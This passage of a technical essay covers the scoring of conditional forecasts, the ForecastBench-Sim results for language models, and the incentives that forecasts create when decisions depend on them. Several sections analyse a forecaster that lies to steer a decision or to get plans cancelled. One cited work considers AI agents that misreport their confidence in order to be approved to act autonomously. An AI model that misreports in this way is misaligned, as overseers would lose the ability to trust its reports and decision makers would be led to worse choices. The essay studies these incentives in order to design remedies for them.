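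Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, study the extreme form of this problem, in which people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe. Forecasters then get no credit for correctly judging a catastrophe unlikely when none occurs, so always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. One of their examples is the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public. The scientists were eventually acquitted.

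Their simulation shows how badly the selection can mislead. Each outcome is the sum of a signal, with variance 1/3, and noise, with variance 2/3. A well-informed forecaster knows the signal and gives the correct distribution. An uninformed one always gives the overall distribution. An "extremist" knows the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast, an error of 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. The table gives average scores over all 10,000 cases and over the top 5% of outcomes. The CRPS, or continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so lower is better.

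| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% | Log score, all cases | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.46 | 0.96 | −1.22 | −2.30 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 | −1.42 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | −5.90 | −1.88 |

Under both rules, the extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the top 5%. So a proper score can still favor the worst forecaster if the evaluator applies it to the wrong cases. The reversal disappears when the signal is strong enough to make the outcomes largely predictable, but forecasters of politics or technology rarely have a signal that strong.

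Even an evaluator who keeps all the data can create a milder version of this problem by sorting cases by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday, after which people ask whether the sell-out had been forecast. Suppose that half of all projects have a 90% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, and a forecaster gives each project its true chance. The projects that fail come mostly from the riskier half, but the forecaster still gave them a 57% chance of success on average. Someone who looked only at the failures would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was too optimistic. The evaluator can avoid this error by grouping projects by forecast instead, and checking whether about 90% of those given a 90% chance succeeded.

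People have good reasons to care more about disasters, and one proper way to do so is the censored likelihood score, which Lerch and colleagues test. If the outcome passes a threshold, the forecaster gets the log of the probability density given to that exact outcome. Otherwise, the forecaster gets the log of the total probability given to everything below the threshold. This is equivalent to scoring a two-stage chain with the log score. The first stage is whether the outcome will pass the threshold, and the second is how far past it will go, which is called off if the outcome doesn't pass. When no disaster occurs, the extremist's forecasts of how severe one would be go unscored, but the false alarms at the first stage are still penalized. In the simulation, this score ranks the well-informed forecaster first again, at −0.164, followed by the uninformed one at −0.204 and the extremist at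 −2.205.

It is less clear that such weighting helps identify the better forecaster. Lerch and colleagues ran tests in which one of two competing forecasts was exactly right. They found that the plain log score generally picked out the right forecast at least as well as the weighted scores did, and much better when the threshold was far out in the tail. They attribute this to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions compares the log probabilities of all the data.

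### How much evidence a condition costs

Calling off a question doesn't weaken the forecaster's incentive to be honest, but it leaves the evaluator with no evidence about how good the forecast of B was. In a long chain, this can happen to many of the forecasts. If each of ten stages has a 0.8 chance of success once reached, the plan gets to the tenth with probability 0.8^9, or 13%. On average, only about 4.5 of the ten forecasts are scored, mostly those for the early stages.

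Suppose two forecasters disagree only about stage ten, where one correctly says 0.8 and the other says 0.6. Each time a plan reaches that stage, the accurate forecaster scores 0.092 nats better on average, with a standard deviation of 0.39. It takes about 74 scored forecasts for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. The evaluator would need about 74 plans if the disagreement were about stage one, but needs about 550 for stage ten because most plans never get that far.

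Branching increases the number of conditional forecasts that can never be scored. The full tree for ten yes/no variables contains 1,023 conditional forecasts, one for each point at which events could go either way. Events follow only one path through the tree, so only ten of the forecasts can be scored. An AI system can fill in the other 1,013 in seconds, but no outcome will ever show whether they were accurate.

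A different scoring formula can't recover the evidence lost when a condition doesn't occur. Dividing each score by the probability of its condition (inverse-probability weighting) gives rare conditions as much weight on average as common ones, but it makes a few lucky or unlucky cases count enormously. It helps to ask about many similar plans, choose conditions more carefully, or run the same events more than once.

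### Which conditions are worth asking about

A condition earns its place if learning whether it occurred would change the forecast of something that matters. The Brier score gives a simple measure of this. If B has probability $p_1$ when A occurs and $p_0$ when it doesn't, then knowing about A improves the expected Brier score of an honest forecast of B by

$$P(A)\,\big(1-P(A)\big)\,(p_1-p_0)^2.$$

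An unlikely condition can be more informative than a likely one, as measured by the expected squared change in the probability of the outcome, B. Suppose B has a probability of 0.1. An event with a 50% chance of happening that would move B's probability to 0.14 if it happens and 0.06 if it doesn't scores 0.0016 on this measure. An event with a 2% chance that would raise B's probability to 0.5 scores 0.0033, about twice as much. But the questions that are most informative for a decision-maker are often among the hardest to score, because a forecast that depends on an event like the second one can be scored only about once in fifty tries.

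The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees for finding such questions. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead into it. In the institute's study, interviewers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters which nearer-term events would most change their minds about the risk from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which the researchers used to calculate how much the answer to each question would be expected to shift a forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. The tree questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

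That is a large difference, but it comes from eight people and measures how much they expected to change their minds. Whether they would be right to do so depends on conditional forecasts that nobody can score yet. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of ten questions based on the study, is set to end in July 2100.

Metaculus also has a standard format called the conditional pair. Forecasters give the probability of B twice, once assuming that A happens and once assuming that it doesn't. Once A is resolved, the site scores the forecast whose assumption held and annuls the other. A pair therefore always yields some evidence, whereas a single conditional question may yield none. But this is least useful when A is unlikely. In the example with the 2% event, the forecast assuming that A doesn't happen is 0.092, close to the overall 0.1. So 98% of the time, the evaluator learns how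 well the forecaster predicts B in normal times, which an unconditional question would have shown anyway.

### Running the same events again

An evaluator can rerun a simulated world to see what would have happened if the condition had been met. In 2017, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, proposed doing this in a programme called FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings). Lee and colleagues write that forecasters would read reports of *Civilization* games played by computers, and IARPA would score their counterfactual forecasts by rerunning the games.

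ForecastBench-Sim applies the same idea to language models. Lee and colleagues began with a strategy-game test. The current version, for which the researchers ran the models in September 2026, has three simulators: Micropolis, an open-source release of the city-building game *SimCity*; FreeCiv, an open-source relative of *Civilization*; and Starsim, which models the spread of disease. The software runs a world up to a chosen moment, saves it, and writes a report of its state and history. Language models make forecasts from this report. The software then runs the saved world forward, generally 1,000 times, with different random numbers each time.

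An event's probability is the share of replays in which it happens. For a conditional question, the researchers counted only the replays in which the condition held, and they used a condition only if it held in at least 100. In the real world, a conditional question is called off if its condition doesn't occur, so the forecast can't be scored. With replays, a condition that occurs one time in ten still gives the evaluator about a hundred examples of what follows it.

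Lee and colleagues can then treat the replay probability as the truth and report excess scores, which removes most of the luck. If the true probability of an event is 0.5, it takes about 400 real outcomes for the expected score gap between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4 to reach twice its standard error. A thousand replays estimate the probability to within about 0.016, so a single question is nearly enough to tell the two forecasts apart. They use the excess Brier score for most yes/no questions and the excess log score in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats) for rare events, those with probabilities up to 0.05.

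They tested 24 models, from Llama 4 Scout to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared each with a simple baseline.

| Test | Questions | Baseline | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare events in the city game | 940 | How often the same thing happened in other cities | 16 of 24 |
| Rare events in the strategy game | 300 | How often the same thing happened in other games | 9 of 24 |
| Revealed facts in the strategy game | 400 | The same, ignoring the fact | 0 of 24 |
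| Vaccination in the epidemic model | 24 | Infections in other epidemics without a vaccine | 23 of 23 |

### Good direction, bad size

The test with revealed facts comes closest to an ordinary conditional question. Five computer-controlled civilizations play to turn 60, and a model forecasts something about a later turn. It then receives one true fact about turns 61 to 90 and answers the same question again. For instance, it might forecast whether two civilizations will agree to a cease-fire by turn 120, then update that forecast given that a third has gained at least four cities. The most common facts were that a civilization had lost at least three cities or that two civilizations had gone to war.

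When a fact shifted the true probability by more than 0.05, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. Yet their second forecasts were on average no better than their first. The mean gain in Brier score was −0.002, and only seven models improved. The problem was the size of the updates, which varied widely from one kind of question to another, with no consistent tendency to be too large or too small. Oddly, the models did worst where the fact bore most directly on the question, as when they learned that a civilization had lost three cities and had to forecast its number of cities. Their scores worsened by an average of 0.053 on those questions and improved by 0.006 on the other 344.

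These gains are a poor measure of updating because they mix the update with the error in the starting forecast. Suppose a fact raises the true probability from 0.5 to 0.6. A model that starts at 0.7 and correctly adds 0.1 ends at 0.8, and its squared error relative to 0.6 grows from 0.01 to 0.04. A model that starts at 0.3 and moves three times as far as it should ends at 0.6 and gets a perfect score. Lee and colleagues make the same point algebraically. Comparing the change in the forecast with the change in the true probability instead would be a useful diagnostic. It would be a bad training reward, though, because a model could shift both its forecasts by the same amount without penalty.

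The models' starting forecasts were the larger problem. After learning the fact, the models had an average excess Brier score of 0.119. A forecaster who started from the true probability and then ignored the fact would have scored 0.015. Most of the models' error on these conditional questions therefore came from not knowing how this kind of game tends to go, rather than from mishandling the conditions. No model beat the baseline's score of 0.064, but the baseline had an advantage because it drew on how similar questions turned out in the seven other games, which the models never saw.

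### Why vaccination was easier

In the epidemic test, the condition is an intervention rather than a revealed fact. For each world of 5,000 people, a model receives a report on the first 20 days of an outbreak. It is also told that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population will get a vaccine on day 21 that cuts the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. The model then forecasts the number of new infections by day 40 or day 60 as a set of percentiles, which Lee and colleagues score with an approximation to the CRPS.

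All 23 ranked models beat the independence baseline, which forecasts as though the vaccine made no difference. Their average excess scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.82 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 2.86 for the baseline. One unit is 200 people at day 40 and 300 at day 60. The one unranked model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, answered only 21 of the 24 questions.

The baseline is much easier to beat here than in the strategy game, which may explain why the results look opposite. In the slowest-spreading epidemic, the median number of new infections by day 60 is 2,824 without a vaccine and 55 when 90% of people get one, so any forecaster who takes the vaccine into account will do better than one who ignores it. More tellingly, 22 of the 23 models did better than they would have by reusing their own no-vaccine forecasts, so they were making real use of the condition. Without a vaccine, only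 seven of 24 models beat a forecast made from the standard textbook equations for an epidemic and only the numbers printed in the report.

Forecasting results also correlated more strongly with general ability for vaccination (0.67) than for revealed facts (0.38), with ability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many public benchmarks. A speculative explanation is that a vaccine's effect follows from rules that the report states, whereas a model has to estimate the effect of losing three cities from its intuition about the game.

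### What the models couldn't see

Every model overestimated rare events. In the city game, the models' average forecasts ranged from 0.05 to 0.30 for events with an average probability of 0.015. In the strategy game, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.34 for events with an average probability of 0.02. No model beat a constant forecast of 0.05 in either game, although that constant was chosen with the knowledge that all the questions are about rare events.

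Lee and colleagues chose these questions by their replay probabilities, before looking at any single outcome, to avoid rewarding exaggeration in the way Lerch and colleagues had described. This keeps luck from affecting which questions are chosen, but the choice still depends on information the models lack. The replays start from the complete saved state of the world, while the models see only a written report, which for the strategy game has no map. Suppose two games look identical in the report, but an event has a probability of 0.01 in one and 0.39 in the other. A sensible reader would say 0.2 for both. A set of rare events includes only the first game, so the reader appears to overestimate the risk twentyfold.

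Some of the overestimation probably comes from sorting the questions by true probability. In the strategy game, the baseline built from other games also gave the rare events an average of 0.17. The models underestimated events with middling probabilities, giving them an average of 0.31 when the true average was 0.50, so they were not simply too ready to expect things to happen. Their forecasts barely tracked the true probabilities, with a correlation of 0.19. Sorting the questions by forecast instead would give a fairer test of whether the models exaggerate small risks.

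Models see a report rather than the full state, and this affects every excess score in the benchmark. A score of zero may be impossible with only the report, so part of what looks like bad forecasting may be due to missing information. The epidemic equations show that better forecasts were possible in that simulator. The strategy game has no equivalent, so it is hard to say how well a perfect reader of the report would do. Lee and colleagues suggest giving models the full state, or varying how much of it they see.

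The researchers also used only eight strategy games and four epidemics, and they ran the models at the lowest reasoning setting available. When they raised the setting for seven models on 200 strategy-game questions, five improved, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5.

At least one of the failures also occurs outside the simulators. In the strategy game's longest-range forecasts, the outcome exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, when it should have been at most 25%. Lee and colleagues then asked 28 models to forecast measles cases in US states in seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, actual cases exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time.

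## What if the forecast decides which branch is taken?

The called-off rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't influence whether its condition occurs. Forecasts of plans often do, because people ask for them to help choose a plan. A funder who compares two projects pays for the more promising one, and nobody sees how the other would have gone. A forecaster can therefore get a better score by steering the funder towards the project that is easier to predict.

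Boeken and colleagues give an example adapted from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker has two possible actions and takes the one with the higher forecast. The first succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. If the forecaster honestly reports these probabilities, the decision maker takes the first action, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, the decision maker takes the second. This lowers the forecaster's expected loss to 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.19, but halves the chance of success.

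An evaluator would find nothing wrong afterwards, because the forecast for the long shot was accurate and no outcome ever tests the false one. Switching to the log score doesn't help, since lying still cuts the expected loss from 0.69 nats to 0.56. A forecaster who can choose which event gets tested can reduce even the $p(1-p)$ part of the expected Brier loss by picking the event whose outcome is closest to certain, whether that outcome is good or bad.

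In a chain, this can give the forecaster a reason to get plans cancelled. Suppose the three-stage plan has passed stage one, and its funder will cancel it if the forecast for stage two is below 0.6. An honest forecaster reports 0.75, the plan continues, and the expected Brier losses at the last two stages total 0.375. A forecaster who reports 0.5 gets the plan cancelled and has a loss of zero, because called-off forecasts score zero.

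Subtracting the score of a reference forecast changes which branch the forecaster wants taken, but still leaves an incentive to steer the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher forecast chance of a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert believes that solar's chance is 1/3, and will be paid the improvement in the quadratic score (a version of the Brier score) for the investment the company makes. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

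A later trader could profit by correcting the claim about wind, but correcting a lie is not always profitable. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) discusses another example from Othman and Sandholm, in which the current forecasts are 0.8 for one action, which is correct, and 0.3 for another, which should be 0.75. A trader who corrects the 0.3 earns nothing, because the decision maker still takes the first action. A trader who raises it to 0.81 earns about 0.20, because the decision maker switches to the second action. A later trader who lowers the 0.81 to 0.75 earns nothing, because the decision maker then returns to the first action, whose forecast was already correct.

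### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

If a forecast affects the outcome, it is correct when it matches the probability that results from publishing it. There may be several such forecasts or none.

Suppose a project's investors stay only if its published chance of success is at least 0.5. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if they stay and 0.1 if they leave. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.1 are then both correct, because the investors' response makes each one accurate. But the expected Brier loss is 0.16 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by publishing 0.1, which drives the investors away and makes the project likely to fail.

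Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example with no correct forecast. A wave of Covid-19 cases is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and officials impose distancing only if the forecast probability of a wave is above one half. A forecast above one half is therefore followed by no wave, and any other forecast is followed by a wave. Asking for two conditional forecasts avoids the problem, because the correct probabilities are 0 with distancing and 1 without it, whatever the officials then do.

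This solution requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the condition. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast could also affect the outcome in another way, there may be no correct conditional forecast. For example, staff who read a bleak forecast might stop trying, and conditioning on whether the funder pays for the project wouldn't remove that effect.

### What the impossibility results rule out

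Conditional forecasts can restore a correct answer, but they don't remove the incentive to steer the decision. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule is strictly proper if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. This is because if the forecaster reports 0.1 for the long shot instead of 0.25, the decision maker still takes the toss-up, so nothing observable changes and the score can't change either. Chen and Kash extend the result to many decision rules that are partly random but still exclude some actions.

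When the decision maker chooses the action most likely to succeed, a scoring rule can still achieve a weaker goal and be *quasi-strictly proper*. This means that honesty gives the best expected score, and any report that scores equally well in expectation is accurate about every action the decision maker might take.

The limits are tighter with more than two outcomes. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. It shows that if the payment must never give the expert a reason to recommend a worse action, it can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected utility, the average value of its outcome to the decision maker. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a quadratic scoring rule, an honest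 forecast scores 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one. Rewarding experts for predicting the details therefore encourages them to recommend bad actions with predictable outcomes.

Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result, which covers any link between forecasts and actions. They show that no ordinary scoring rule works for every link if it uses only the forecast for the action taken. The result holds whenever a somewhat wrong forecast of an easy event can outscore a correct forecast of a hard one, as it can under the Brier and log scores. For example, suppose the decision maker takes the long shot only if its forecast is at least 0.4 and the toss-up's is at most 0.4. The forecaster then does best by reporting 0.4 for both, with an expected loss of 0.21, so even the forecast for the action taken is wrong. If the decision maker picks at random a third of the time and otherwise follows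 this rule, lying still has a lower expected loss than honesty, 0.22 rather than 0.24.

The proof allows decision makers to use forecasts in perverse ways, so it doesn't show that every way of using them is unsafe. An evaluator who knows how the decision maker will respond can design a payment for that case.

These results also assume that the forecaster cares only about the score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers AI agents whose reported confidence determines whether they may act autonomously. Every task is scored, so an agent can't use its report to avoid being scored, but it can still gain by misreporting its confidence because it also has an interest in being approved.

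### Choosing at random

The table shows how the main remedies perform in the example with the toss-up and the long shot. All figures are expected rewards, so higher is better.

| Payment | Honest report (0.5, 0.25) | Steering report (0.2, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Random choice, with the Brier score divided by the probability of the action taken | −0.44 | −0.53 |
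| 1 if the action succeeds | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The same, plus 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Minus an unbiased estimate of the excess Brier loss | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score minus that of an honest rival | 0 | −0.09 |

In the method of Chen and colleagues, the decision maker chooses at random and gives every action some chance. If an action *a* has probability *φ*(*a*) and the decision maker takes it, the forecaster's score is divided by *φ*(*a*). This is inverse-probability weighting. With a forecast $q_a$ and a true probability $p_a$ for each action, the expected reward is

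$$\sum_a \varphi(a)\,\frac{\bar S(q_a,p_a)}{\varphi(a)}=\sum_a \bar S(q_a,p_a).$$

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster's expected total score is the same as if the decision maker had tested every action. Forecasting honestly is therefore the only way to maximize that expected score, even if the decision maker takes the best-looking action 99% of the time.

The decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse. Giving the long shot a 10% chance of being chosen lowers the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.475. A smaller chance lowers it by less but makes the payments more erratic. If the chance is 1%, the long shot's Brier loss is multiplied by 100. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.25 then loses nothing on that forecast 99% of the time, and otherwise loses about 6 if the long shot fails or about 56 if it succeeds. The decision maker must also take the long shot whenever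 it is chosen, or the forecaster will have no reason to believe the next promise.

Random choice works best when a wrong choice does little harm. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a way to forecast which published findings would hold up if someone repeated the study. Each study could have the same 5% chance of being selected for a repeat, with payoffs multiplied by 20. Choosing at random does little harm here because the aim is only to check the studies. Wang and Pfeiffer's *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that traders in a market with payoffs scaled this way expect the same payoffs as in separate, strictly proper markets for each action.

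Uncertainty about other people's reports can sometimes replace deliberate randomness. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), several people report at the same time. Under certain conditions, none of them knows which action the combined reports will lead to, so each has a reason to report honestly on every action, even if the decision rule isn't random.

### Giving the forecaster a share in the outcome

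A simpler remedy is to pay the forecaster in proportion to the decision maker's utility. If the forecaster earns 1 only when the action succeeds, steering the decision maker from the toss-up to the long shot halves the expected payment. But the forecaster would earn just as much by reporting 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 and 0.25, because the decision maker would still take the toss-up. The payment therefore produces good recommendations, but the probabilities may be inaccurate.

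Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a decision maker can learn the expected utility by selling shares in the project at a rising price. Suppose each share pays *y*, which is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the price of the next sliver of a share equals the quantity already bought. An expert who expects a share to pay *q* buys until the price reaches *q*, spending *q*²/2 in total. The expert's profit is *qy* − *q*²/2, and doubling it gives

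$$2qy-q^2=y-(q-y)^2.$$

This reward is the outcome *y* minus the Brier loss. An honest forecaster's expected reward is then *p*², or 0.25 for the toss-up and about 0.06 for the long shot. So for a single forecaster and a yes/no outcome, adding *y* to the Brier score is enough to stop the steering.

It isn't enough in a market that pays each trader the improvement over the previous forecast. Both scores include the same *y*, which cancels in the subtraction, so the trader in the earlier example could profit by reporting 0.81. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when several experts advise, none of them must be able to profit from the project's failure, which rules out short-selling. Their results also mean that a rule that strictly rewards honesty has to pay some experts whose information turns out to be useless.

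Boeken and colleagues show how to get an honest forecast of all the outcomes of the chosen action, when there are more than two. The payment is

$$U(a,y)+\Delta\,S'(q_a,y),$$

where *U* is the decision maker's utility and *S*′ is a strictly proper score, both between 0 and 1. The weight Δ must be smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions, so that no gain in accuracy can make up for a worse action. Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit still holds because they require a payment that works for all beliefs, including those under which two actions are almost equally good. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing a minimum gap in advance. If the best two actions might differ by only 0.01, the accuracy bonus has to be less than 1% of the utility scale, which is little reason to work on the details.

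### Scoring only the avoidable error

Steering works because some events are harder to predict than others, so another remedy is to remove that difficulty from the score. Boeken and colleagues do this with an unbiased estimate of the excess Brier loss, which they call the divergence. If the decision maker takes the same action *n* times and a share $\hat p$ of the attempts succeed, the estimate is

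$$(\hat p-q)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

If the toss-up is attempted twice with a forecast of 0.5, the estimate is 0.25 when the attempts turn out alike and −0.25 when they differ. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is zero, as it should be for a correct forecast. The method needs at least two observed outcomes for any action taken, which is easy in a simulator and possible for a policy that many towns try, but not for a merger or a war.

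Even with enough data, this payment doesn't guarantee a good decision. An honest forecaster expects a payment of zero, but so does one who steers the decision towards the long shot and forecasts it accurately. Giving the forecaster a small share in the outcome as well breaks the tie in favour of the better action. It also removes the need for a known gap in utility, because an accurate forecaster no longer loses anything by recommending an action that is hard to predict.

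### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition instead. With two forecasters, each gets their own score minus the other's, so the net scores always sum to zero. A forecaster who steers the decision towards an easily predicted event raises both scores equally and gains nothing. The decision maker also has to follow an "optimistic" rule, which chooses the action with the highest forecast from any forecaster.

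Suppose both forecasters report 0.2 for the toss-up and 0.25 for the long shot. Either one can raise its expected score by 0.09 by reporting 0.5 for the toss-up, because the decision maker will then take the toss-up and the rival's forecast will score worse on average. Overrating an action also fails, because the decision maker takes that action and the error is exposed. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium each forecaster has an expected score of zero and the decision maker takes the best action. Forecasters can't raise their combined payment by colluding, though they could still collude to serve an outside interest in the decision.

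Competition between two forecasters encourages honest reports only if they are about equally well informed. Suppose both know that the toss-up has a 0.5 chance of success, but only forecaster A knows that another action has a 0.4 chance, and forecaster B reports 0 for it. If A reports 0.4, the decision maker takes the toss-up and the two tie. If A reports 0.51, the decision maker takes the other action, and A expects to outscore B by about 0.15. Two copies of one AI model would be about equally well informed, but they might share mistakes, which competition between them wouldn't reveal.

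*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a similar game to test whether a decision maker knows as much as a rival. With a suitable score, a decision maker who knows at least as much as the rival can guarantee an expected score of zero, but a rival who knows more can push the expected score below zero.

### Observing an action and taking it

All these remedies treat the probability of success given that an action is taken as the probability of success that the action would cause. The two can differ even if nobody lies. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a company's board privately learns which. The board expands the company with probability 0.9 in a strong economy and 0.1 in a weak one. In either economy, expanding lowers the chance of a profit by 0.1.

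| | Strong economy | Weak economy | Average effect of the action | What people see when the board decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if the company expands | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Profit if it doesn't | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Expansion lowers the company's chance of making a profit, but the company profits in 65% of the cases in which it expands and only 35% of those in which it doesn't, because the board usually expands when times are good. Statisticians call this confounding. They write the probability of profit if the company were made to expand, whatever the conditions, as *P*(profit | do(expand)), which is 0.45 here. They write the probability of profit in cases where the board chose to expand as *P*(profit | expand), which is 0.65.

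Under the called-off rule, the best report is 0.65. A better scoring rule wouldn't change this, because the company does make a profit 65% of the time when it expands. If the board decided by coin flip, the economy would no longer influence the decision, and both quantities would be 0.45. Random choice therefore fixes confounding as well as steering.

### The dispute over futarchy

Futarchy, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, is a form of government in which conditional prediction markets choose policies. Voters would decide what to aim for, and traders would bet on how well each policy would achieve it. A contract that costs 12 cents might pay a dollar if the policy is adopted and works, and nothing if it is adopted and fails. If the policy isn't adopted, the trader would get the 12 cents back.

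The blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that even perfect conditional prices would be the wrong numbers, because they measure what people would expect after observing a decision rather than the decision's effect. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) had compared conditional markets to observational studies. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point earlier, using an imagined election in which confounding leads a futarchy to the wrong choice.

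Futarchy doesn't always avoid the board's problem, even though prices make the decision. A game with two coins shows this. Coin One lands heads 60% of the time, while Coin Two is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. A contract on each coin pays a dollar for heads if the organisers flip that coin and refunds the price if they don't. They will flip the coin whose contract has the higher closing price. There is a 50% chance that someone who has inspected Coin Two will trade at the last moment, too late for anyone to respond.

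If the inspector finds two tails, they push down the price of Coin Two, so the organisers flip Coin One and refund everyone who bought Coin Two. Buyers therefore avoid a loss in half of the cases in which Coin Two has two tails. When the organisers do flip Coin Two, it lands heads two thirds of the time, so its contract is worth about 67 cents, compared with 60 for Coin One. If the inspector doesn't turn up, the organisers flip Coin Two because its price is higher. Given what anyone knows at that point, this is the worse choice, even though every trader has priced the contracts correctly.

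Defenders of futarchy reply that prices only need to rank the options correctly. If the inspector always came, the early price of Coin Two would be close to a dollar, far above its 50% chance of heads, but the organisers would still always flip the better coin. If traders know everything that will influence the decision by the time they set the final prices, they learn nothing more from the decision, so the bias disappears. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies to Dynomight that prices conditional on random decisions also solve the problem.

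In 2022, Dynomight had also suggested randomising decisions, so the two sides agree on at least one remedy, but they disagree about how much the problem matters when decisions aren't random. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* takes the harsher view that futarchy confuses markets that only predict events with markets that influence them.

Randomising can also weaken traders' incentives. If only 1% of decisions are random and only those contracts pay out, a trader who spots a ten-cent error expects to earn a tenth of a cent per contract. Paying 100 times as much on those contracts restores the incentive, but someone has to guarantee the larger payouts.

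"Minor" seems a fair description for small, repeated decisions, where an organisation can tolerate choosing at random, and for decisions that depend only on information the traders already have. Dynomight's criticism is much more serious for one-off choices by people with private information, such as whether to fire a chief executive, because the prices may favour the wrong option and choosing at random is hardly acceptable.

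Replacing the traders with an AI system doesn't avoid confounding. When a user asks the system what would happen if the company expanded regardless of the state of the economy, the correct answer is 0.45. But if the system's developers score that answer only when the board has chosen to expand, they will train the system to output 0.65.

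## How can scenarios, dates and quantities be scored?

Planners also want to know when a stage will finish, what it will cost and how events might unfold. An AI system often answers with a date, a number or a batch of simulated storylines. The log score doesn't work on a batch of storylines. If 500 simulated futures all differ from the real one in some detail, the real one has a frequency of zero among them, which gives a log score of minus infinity. The usual scores for such forecasts instead measure how far the samples are from the outcome.

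### Scoring a single number

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the sum of Brier scores over all thresholds, can also be written in terms of distances. Let *F*(*z*) be the forecast probability that a quantity will be at most *z*, let *y* be the outcome, and let *X* and *X*′ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|,$$

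where the indicator is 1 if *y* ≤ *z* and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. Without the subtraction, forecasters would do best by putting all their probability on the median and hiding their uncertainty. With it, the score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

The right-hand side can also be used to estimate the score from samples. Suppose a model simulates a project three times and gets 4, 6 and 11 months, and the real project takes 7. The samples are on average 2.67 months from the outcome. The average distance between two samples, including each sample's zero distance from itself, is 3.11 months. The CRPS is 2.67 − 3.11/2, or about 1.11 months. If a forecaster gives only one number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

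### Scoring a whole path

In the three-stage plan, write 1 for each stage that succeeds and 0 for each that doesn't. The four endings are then the vectors (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The *energy score* is the CRPS with straight-line distance between vectors in place of distance between numbers:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb E\|X-y\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|X-X'\|\approx\frac1M\sum_{m}\|x_m-y\|-\frac1{2M^2}\sum_{m,n}\|x_m-x_n\|,$$

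where $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are the samples. Epidemiologists already use it this way. *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* follows a forecasting hub that applies the energy score to samples of the future mix of virus variants (2026).

The *variogram score* looks at the differences between pairs of components:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\Big(\mathbb E|X_i-X_j|^p-|y_i-y_j|^p\Big)^2.$$

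The evaluator chooses the weights $w_{ij}$ and the power *p*, and estimates the expectation by averaging over the samples. Lower is better for both scores. The energy score is strictly proper, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that the variogram score is proper but not strictly so.

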